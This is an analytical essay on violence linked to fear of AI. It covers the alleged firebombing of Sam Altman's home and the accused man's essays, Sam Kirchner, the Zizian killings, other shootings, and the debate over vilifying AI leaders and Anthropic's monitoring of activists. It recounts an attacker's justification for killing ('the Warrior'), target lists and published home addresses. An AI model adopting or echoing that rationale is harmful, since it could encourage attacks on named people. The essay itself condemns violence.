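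The remedies Moreno-Gama proposed in *AI Existential Risk* made him seem peaceful. He wanted an end to new data centres and AI research, an agreement with China, and treaties like those on nuclear weapons. He asked readers to share information, campaign and protest. Thousands of peaceful people ask for the same things. He also wrote that nothing was more pathetic than "letting evil occur and doing nothing to stop it", though a speaker at a lawful rally might easily say that too.

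The end of *A Eulogy for Man* is more alarming. Moreno-Gama admired two types of people who serve ideas greater than themselves: the Martyr, who will die for those ideas, and the Warrior, who will also kill for them. But he warned that neither can be certain of having acted for good. He wrote that a Warrior may have to live with having killed someone for nothing, "for no change would follow after him". Earlier in the essay, he had called endangering human lives evil.

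He had therefore considered the main practical argument against attacking one person in a race, that the race would continue. If the allegations are true, he went ahead anyway. He seems to have regarded the possibility of a pointless killing as a burden the Warrior must accept rather than a reason not to attack.

These essays suggest that someone who blames the race to build AI can still be dangerous. They do not test whether blaming *only* the race is safe, because Moreno-Gama never did that for long. His reasoning suggests that people who blame the race are most likely to start blaming villains when they have no explanation for the builders' behaviour. A writer who explained why decent people might feel unable to stop would at least give readers one. Moreno-Gama had probably met that explanation, since he wrote about a race himself, but he still preferred to believe that the builders were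 psychopaths.

### Psychosis, PauseAI and a possible helper

Ward told reporters in April that Moreno-Gama had been having "an acute mental health crisis". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the court heard at the July hearing that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for the moment. A month earlier, Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) had reported that his lawyers were seeking diversion.

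The diagnosis is stronger evidence than the claim about his state of mind that night, which comes from his defense lawyer. Prosecutors allege that he planned his actions, crossing the country with a purpose, writing a list and going on to a second target. Planning does not rule out psychosis, since a person can prepare carefully for something he believes is necessary because of a delusion.

An illness would not make his beliefs irrelevant either. Very few people with psychosis attack anyone, and the same is true of people who fear AI. If Ward is right, illness may help explain why he acted when others with the same beliefs did not, while the beliefs explain why he chose Altman's house. The illness may also have shaped the beliefs. His essays are mostly orderly and draw on arguments that many healthy people accept, but a blog post from the winter cannot show how he was thinking in April.

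It is also unclear whether he acted alone. Maxwell, relying on records obtained by the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout. He spent that night in Redding, a city in the far north of California, and returned the next day. The authorities had not said why he went. Two days after the firebombing, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered in his name. The phone call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but an accomplice would make it harder to explain the attack by one man's illness.

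Early reports called Moreno-Gama a follower of PauseAI. The group replied that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. On the server he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator warned him that the group banned people who called for violence.

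Someone announcing a petition could have written the same sentence, and a warning was a reasonable response. After the attack, PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama's account. It also argued that if people with legitimate fears have no peaceful outlet, more of them may act alone and without support. PauseAI has an interest in that argument, and Moreno-Gama did have a peaceful outlet, though he hardly used it. But an organization that knows someone only from 34 messages is unlikely to notice that he is in trouble.

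### The disappearance of Sam Kirchner

In November 2025 Stop AI announced that Sam Kirchner, one of its two founders, had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies, so it alerted the police and the companies' security staff. OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. Kirchner had already left his home. At the start of 2026 he was still missing, and no attack had followed.

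Kirchner clearly expected a catastrophe, and he held AI companies responsible for it. There is less evidence that he thought the people in them were evil, though he had compared their work to murder. Nobody has produced a list of his targets. The reported threats concerned OpenAI's offices and whoever might be in them. Callers told the police about them, so it is uncertain exactly what he said.

He was also facing a criminal case over his protests, had quarrelled with his friends about money, and was losing the group he had helped to start. He had harshly criticized OpenAI in public for over a year, and during that time he protested by sitting in front of its gates and letting the police arrest him. So his beliefs about the company alone do not explain why he allegedly gave up nonviolence that particular week.

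### The Zizians

The Zizians, a loose circle around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz, have an indirect connection with fear of AI. LaSota moved to the San Francisco area in 2016, hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe, and met others there who shared that aim. LaSota then fell out with the organizations working to prevent such a catastrophe, accusing them of corruption and of mistreating transgender women. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside a retreat of the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills and had close ties to Yudkowsky's institute.

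LaSota taught that each half of the brain has its own self, which is either good or not good. In this theory, most people are good in neither half, and very few are good in both. "Not good" is a weaker charge than "evil", since it might describe someone who is merely selfish. But LaSota treated it as a largely fixed part of a person's nature, which makes the theory closer to Christian Identity's doctrine of birth than to Moreno-Gama's idea of a wandering majority. Most of the circle were also strict vegans who considered killing animals for food an atrocity, and so saw nearly everyone they met as taking part in one.

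The authorities have linked the circle to six deaths:

- In November 2022, tenants facing eviction in Vallejo, California, allegedly stabbed their landlord, Curtis Lind, with a sword. He lost an eye and shot one of them, Emma Borhanian, dead.
- Weeks later, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko at their home in Pennsylvania. Their daughter belonged to the circle.
- In January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack.
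- Three days after that, a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and a member of the circle, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in a gunfight during a traffic stop in Vermont.

Prosecutors charged one associate with murdering Lind and another with murdering Maland. Neither case had come to trial by the end of 2025, and nobody had been charged with murdering the Zajkos. Maryland police arrested LaSota in February 2025 on trespassing and weapons charges, not for any of the killings.

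None of the dead built AI or ran a company that did. Lind was a landlord seeking rent and later a witness, and Maland was taking part in a traffic stop. LaSota's other ideas seem more relevant to these deaths than the danger of AI. One, adapted from a branch of decision theory popular among people who study AI risk, was that a person should never give in to coercion, because no one has a reason to threaten someone who is certain to fight back. A tenant or driver who took this literally might respond to an eviction or a police stop with violence.

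Fear of AI helped bring the circle together, and the members might not have met if LaSota had never heard of AI risk. But fear of AI is not a known motive for any of the killings. The San Francisco housing market may also have helped bring the members together, since it pushed several of them into living on boats and in trucks. The case is somewhat stronger evidence about dualism, because people who think that almost everyone lacks goodness may find it easier to hurt a stranger. However, many readers of LaSota's blog never harmed anyone.

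### Shots in Indianapolis and San Francisco

In April 2026 someone fired at the home of Ron Gibson, a councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note about data centres. The shooting shows that people can turn to violence over data centres without any known belief that AI will end the world. Residents oppose data centres because of noise, electricity bills, water use or the loss of land, and nearly all of them do so at meetings and in court. A councillor is much easier to reach than the head of a technology company and has a vote on what gets built near his constituents, so if the shooter wanted to stop a project, Gibson was a functional target. The note does not indicate whether the shooter thought him evil, corrupt or wrong.

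There was gunfire outside Altman's home soon after the firebombing. The Advocate reported that police had arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly, not shooting at someone. It gave no motive. Although the gunfire at first looked like a second attack on Altman, it should not count as an attack connected with fear of AI without evidence of a motive.

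| Incident | Expected a catastrophe from AI | Divided people into good and bad | Called particular people evil, or nearly so | Chose targets | What else was present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firebombing of Altman's home | Yes | Partly, with most people in between | Yes | Allegedly a list with addresses | A psychiatric diagnosis, possibly a helper |
| Kirchner's alleged threats | Yes | No clear evidence | Accused developers of something like murder | OpenAI's offices | A court case, a quarrel over money |
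| Zizian killings | LaSota and some others | Yes | Most people, as "not good" | People outside AI | Eviction, a coming trial, a traffic stop |
| Shots at Gibson's home | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A local official | A dispute over data centres |
| Gunfire outside Altman's home | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly nobody | Possibly carelessness |

### What so few cases can show

Only the first of these incidents combines a clear fear of extinction from AI, hostile claims about particular people's nature and an alleged attempt to kill one of them. One case shows that the combination is possible but provides very little evidence of how often it happens.

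If just 1% of American adults seriously fear extinction from AI, that is about 2.5 million people, and one attacker among them is a rate of 0.4 per million. But by chance there could easily have been no attackers, or several. The standard calculation for rare events gives a range of roughly 0.01 to 2.2 per million, so the highest plausible rate is more than two hundred times the lowest. Even at the highest rate, fewer than 3 in every million people with this fear attacked anyone.

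These rates also cannot show whether fear of AI makes people more violent, because a person who doesn't fear AI has no reason to attack Altman over extinction. The right comparison would count attacks of every kind. If Moreno-Gama would have attacked someone over another cause had he never read about AI, then his fear affected whom he attacked but did not add to the number of attacks. If he would otherwise have attacked no one, it added one. His illness, if Ward has described it correctly, makes the first possibility more plausible, but nothing in the public record settles the question.

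Moreno-Gama blamed both the AI race and wicked leaders, which is equally hard to interpret without knowing how many peaceful people do the same. Suppose that people who blame both are ten times as likely to attack as people who blame only the race. (This tenfold risk and the percentages of people who blame both are invented.) If 70% of those who fear AI blame both, a lone attacker has a 96% chance of coming from that group. But the chance would be 70% even if blaming both made no difference, so learning that Moreno-Gama did so would hardly help show whether it makes an attack more likely. If only 10% blame both, the chances are 53% and 10%, so an attacker would be about five times as likely to blame both if doing so were dangerous. Counting how many peaceful people write about AI leaders as he did would therefore be more useful than reading his essays more closely.

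Polls on whether such attacks are acceptable poorly predict how many people would commit one. Wintemute's 2024 survey implies that about five million adults approved of political violence in general. If even one in a thousand of them had attacked someone over AI, there would have been about five thousand attacks.

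## The dispute over naming those responsible for AI risk

The firebombing of Sam Altman's home started an argument about how people who fear AI should talk about the people who build it. Prominent campaigners condemned the attack at once. *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), issued the same day by the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". The argument was about whether to tone down talk of an apocalypse, to state the danger plainly but blame the race to build AI, or to name the people whose choices keep that race going.

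### Toning down the apocalypse

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of alarm about AI, told Fortune that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", even when nobody calls for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which PauseAI's Holly Elmore urges activists to understand how soon extinction might come. Weiss-Blatt granted that Elmore never advocates violence, but objects to how large and near Elmore says the danger is, regardless of who is blamed for it.

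The columnist Wes Martin, in RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, accepts that AI safety raises legitimate questions but thinks the apocalyptic framing may have become "dangerous in itself". He observes that Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of the firebombing, took some of his material from the industry. Moreno-Gama quoted Dario Amodei's phrase for future AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly. Abrams, who wants AI leaders to moderate their language, quotes Amodei's own call for a sober discussion of the risks.

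The best argument for this position is that a frightening message reaches everybody, including the few people who are already close to violence, so speakers should not make it more frightening than the evidence requires. But someone who sincerely expects extinction still wouldn't know what to say. Moreno-Gama is also a poor example of what fear does by itself, because he expected extinction and had also decided that AI leaders were probably psychopaths.

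### Stating the danger and blaming the race

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) refused to soften his prediction and argued that violence could not prevent the disaster. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind tomorrow, he wrote, Google would fire and replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy its chips. If a researcher dropped out, somebody else would make a similar discovery a few months later.

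Yudkowsky thinks that closing 5% of AI research would save no one and would only delay everyone's death slightly. In most other campaigns a partial victory is worth something; stopping one coal plant, for example, leaves the world slightly cooler than it would otherwise be. He concludes that only an international ban on superintelligence can work, backed by state force that people can predict and avoid. He wants Altman to live under that law like everyone else, without fearing "fire in the night".

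Yudkowsky compares private violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would fail however desperate the parent was. One reader replied that this comparison would not persuade an attacker, because an attacker thinks Altman is part of the cause. The reader suggested a man who kills smokers to keep his daughter's cancer from returning. Another reader thought an attacker might hope to frighten other executives into stopping. The argument that companies can replace anyone doesn't fully answer that, since a replacement can be frightened too. Yudkowsky answers it better when he argues that movements that turn violent lose public sympathy, and with it their chance of getting a law passed.

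In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger thezvi took the same position and asked people to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", or saying that the laboratories "brought this on themselves", even if they believe it. He still defended saying that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, which he described as "Not moral blame. Cause and effect." He also criticized PauseAI for calling itself "that peaceful path" in its statement on the attack, because he thought such language could inflame people for little gain.

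PauseAI says it avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would help its cause. Thezvi's advice against insults depends more on their consequences, so he would have less reason to give it if someone showed that they were harmless.

Yudkowsky's own account includes some criticism of the people involved. He writes that investors and founders "have been selected to be blind to difficulties", and he ridicules Elon Musk's plan for a safe superintelligence. Moreno-Gama also thought that the AI race selects for a certain kind of leader, but he expected those leaders to be wicked rather than blind.

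### Naming the people who choose

*A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AI industry*, a comment posted on a forum in 2025, takes the opposite view. It argues that people who fear AI lack "the guts to vilify the AGI [artificial general intelligence] leaders, devs, investors, and apologists" because many of them see the developers as members of their own tribe, and some of the developers are their friends, housemates or relatives.

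People who favour stigma often compare AI with tobacco. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, they say, and superintelligence could kill about 8 billion, yet a job at an AI company carries prestige. They also doubt that everyone is replaceable. Some of the most important advances in AI came from small teams pursuing ideas that were unpopular at the time, and progress might have been much slower without those teams.

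Their main target is the excuse that someone else would build it. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a cynical version, in which developers assume that others will go ahead and decide to get rich before they die. They think this oversimplifies people's psychology but may contain some truth. In his essay after the attack, Yudkowsky wrote that one researcher's resignation would indeed change little, "whether or not you consider it an excuse".

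The prediction that others would do it anyway may be accurate, but that does not make the act right. A getaway driver is guilty even if the gang could easily have found another. But being replaceable affects how much good a person can do by stopping. If a murderer changes his mind, the victim lives, whereas if one AI company stops, the others may build the same machine.

Competition also excuses less than it seems to, because a company that feels unable to leave the race can still choose whether to oppose laws that would slow all its rivals equally. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* criticizes OpenAI for such choices. The company lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for leading AI developers, and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. When another California bill proposed transparency rules, OpenAI had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home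 of an advocate who supported it. Competition may explain why OpenAI wanted weaker rules, but it did not force the company to take these steps.

### Whether to give up villains

The case against calling AI leaders evil rests on four disputable claims: that it makes listeners more hostile to those leaders, that a few listeners may act on that hostility, that blaming competition instead would be just as truthful, and that doing so would lose a movement little political support.

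In experiments, people punished criminals more harshly when the criminals seemed evil, which supports the first step. The strongest objection is that facts cause most of the hostility. Shortly before the attack, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman based on interviews with more than 100 people. According to Mother Jones' *After the Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), most of them described him as power-hungry and manipulative. Thezvi considered the article fair and wrote that if it was incendiary, this was because "the facts are incendiary". This is a reason to publish the facts, but not to call Altman evil. The word may make readers angrier still, and it adds no information about what he did.

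It is harder to establish whether anyone acts on such words. The theory of "stochastic terrorism" holds that hostile speech makes random attacks more likely. Its opponents say it can connect almost any criticism to almost any crime. Yudkowsky adds that a society should not let a possible madman decide what everyone else may discuss. Moreno-Gama also demonized AI leaders even though he recommended a book that mostly treats them as mistaken.

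Wright (2026) replies in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that speakers are not morally responsible for crimes they neither wanted nor encouraged, and that making them legally responsible would threaten democracy. But their words can still make a crime more likely, and a conscientious speaker will want to know which words do so. This is very hard to find out. Suppose, using invented figures, that a speech reaches five million frightened people, and that calling executives murderers raises the number of attackers among them from one to two. The risk would double, but no survey could detect a change in one person out of five million. Speakers therefore have to decide what to drop without good evidence, and they lose less by dropping an insult than by dropping a warning.

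The claim that impersonal language is equally truthful is the weakest of the four. A reader of thezvi's essay objected to separating cause and effect from blame, because drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they never intended but could have foreseen. The comparison shows why leaving people out can mislead. But a prosecutor proves how much the driver drank and how he drove, and doesn't need to prove that he is evil. To be truthful, critics of AI companies therefore need to report decisions and who made them, which they can do without claiming to know whether those people are evil.

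Giving up villains might also weaken the movement. Supporters of stigma hope that shame will discourage talented people from joining AI companies, as it may have done for tobacco. But a graduate can refuse a job at a tobacco company without despising everyone who works there. Gamson thought movements need an adversary, though an adversary does not have to be evil. Contempt could also drive away the industry insiders whom PauseAI recruits. Thezvi thinks that "yelling venom" convinces neither its targets nor most onlookers. Nobody seems to have counted how many supporters or resignations harsh language gains or loses, so both sides are guessing about whether giving up villains would weaken the movement.

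### Three sentences about one decision

A middle course is to criticize decisions and the people who hold the relevant offices, without calling anyone evil and without publishing private details. A real decision can test it. By April 2026 OpenAI had backed a bill in Illinois that would protect it from liability when its models cause serious harm. According to Platformer, the protection would apply only if the company had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally and had agreed to publish safety reports. Critics might describe the decision in any of these ways:

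1. "Competition drives AI companies to seek protection from lawsuits."
2. "OpenAI backed a bill that would limit its liability for serious harm, and its chief executive should withdraw that support."
3. "The murderers behind this bill want a licence to kill, and here is where they live."

The sentence about competition may be true, but nobody who hears it learns which company did what, or whom to ask for a change. It also makes the decision sound unavoidable, though a company can compete without asking for this protection.

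Listeners can check the sentence about OpenAI and know from it what to demand. It would apply equally to a new chief executive who kept backing the bill, and would stop applying to Altman if he withdrew the company's support. OpenAI can respond to it, for instance by pointing out that the bill offers no protection for reckless or intentional harm, which a fair critic would also mention.

No fact about the bill could support the accusation of murder. The accusation doesn't identify anything the accused could correct or the audience could ask them to do. The addresses add nothing to the argument about liability and are useful mainly to someone who wants to go there.

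The middle course is harder to follow when a leader's character bears on the job. Altman asks the public to trust his company with a dangerous technology, so evidence about whether he misleads people is relevant. A reporter can describe what he told his board and what the board later discovered, and readers may reasonably conclude that he is untrustworthy. That is a judgement of character, but it is based on evidence and concerns his fitness for the job. Calling him a psychopath is a diagnosis, which almost none of his critics are qualified to make.

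Naming an office also identifies the person who holds it. Anyone looking for a famous target could find Altman through the sentence about OpenAI's chief executive, though he was famous already. Publishing his address reveals more than naming him does. Thezvi most harshly criticized the San Francisco Standard, which, according to posts he quotes, printed Altman's address and a picture of the house in a report on the gunfire nearby. Keeping such details private would therefore require restraint from reporters who have no quarrel with AI companies.

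### Altman's post and the charge of incitement

On the day of the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and child with a long post about AI. He wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" and mentioned an "incendiary" article about him, apparently the New Yorker's. He also wrote that fear of AI was justified and that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern, and he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Mother Jones took "tactics" to include reporting like the New Yorker's. The Decoder reported that he later called "incendiary" a bad choice of word after a tough day.

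Moreno-Gama had written essays attacking AI leaders before the article appeared, so the article cannot have created his hostility. It could have affected when he acted, but thezvi thinks even that is unlikely.

Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, found the call for calm hollow. Altman himself wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The columnist argued that people who can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are less likely to turn to violence, and that OpenAI was spending money to fight such laws. He added that none of this meant Altman deserved to be attacked.

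Other people in and around the industry blamed the campaigners more directly. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said of the ideas of "the Doomers" that "they do have consequences". Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, called the attack "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. OpenAI accused nobody in its official statement and rejected violence against anyone on either side of the debate (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A later article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' poor opinion of AI.

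Krishnan's charge is wrong about the logic, since the book calls for a treaty and its argument implies that attacking one executive is useless. Critics often cite Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, in which he said that countries enforcing a ban should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In a debate with the podcast host Shapira, the engineer John Alioto called this violent rhetoric that helped create the conditions for the attack. Shapira replied that Yudkowsky was describing how states would enforce a treaty. The sentence supports Shapira's interpretation, though a careless reader might still read it differently.

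Wright thought that if people were going to speculate about causes, they should look at the industry too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had donated $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation and the candidates who support it. Wright did not hold Brockman morally responsible for the firebombing, but he saw no reason to think Yudkowsky's arguments did more to cause it than the impression that rich people were keeping those arguments from getting a fair hearing. Wright was also speculating about the motives of Moreno-Gama, who wrote much more about extinction than about campaign finance in his essays.

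Some AI enthusiasts mocked campaigners for being peaceful. Thezvi collected posts claiming that anyone who believed in extinction and rejected violence must be a coward or a liar. One poster asked Elmore why she didn't bomb a data centre. This reasoning discredits campaigners whatever their position, since they would be dangerous if they supported violence and are called insincere for opposing it. The taunts came closer to encouraging an attack than anything in Yudkowsky's essay did. Yudkowsky advised young readers to ask why an opponent would want them to fight, and answered that violence helps the opponent's side.

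### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

In September 2026 the reporter Boguslaw wrote in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. He called the company's approach "pre-crime", after the science fiction idea of arresting people for crimes they have not yet committed. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

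Anthropic's job advertisements confirm part of the report. The company advertised for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* to "identify, assess, and track global threats", and listed activism among them, between crime and insider risk. According to the same advertisement, a separate team assesses individuals and groups who may endanger staff. In another advertisement, Anthropic sought a specialist to search social media and the dark web for threats to its executives and other staff.

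Boguslaw also quoted a podcast interview with Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre. Ellison said that during one trip a contractor, Samdesk, gave the company about an hour's warning that a protest near an executive had been moved earlier. Staff changed the executive's route and used a hotel's service entrance. Ellison gave the interview in 2025, so the monitoring began before the attack on Altman's home.

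Anthropic faces real threats. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* describes a man who slipped into the company's lobby on 15 April 2026, five days after the firebombing. He told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt. Anthropic told the newspaper that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to notice early when someone is becoming more dangerous.

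In an earlier case, Anthropic told police that a user had told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The company cited its own policy and refused to give police the messages, which made it harder for them to judge how serious the threat was. The man said he had been joking, and nobody charged him. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who had some sympathy for the company because it could be sued if it stayed silent and someone died. But he expected AI companies to report more harmless people as public hatred of the companies grew.

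The advertisements list activism alongside terrorism, with no definition of which activism counts as a threat, so a campaigner who reads them has reason to worry. They do not show that Anthropic keeps files on peaceful critics, though. Steering an executive around a protest does not harm the protesters, and watching someone who has made a threat is ordinary security work.

Terrorism researchers who study the accountability gap warn that treating opposition to AI as a security problem would probably speed up the turn to violence. Surveillance of lawful protest could persuade some people that it is pointless. Mauro Lubrano told Fortune that people should engage with groups that criticize AI and distinguish those that want regulation from those that want to destroy technology by force. Anthropic could draw the same distinction by stating publicly what a person has to do before its security staff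 start tracking them.
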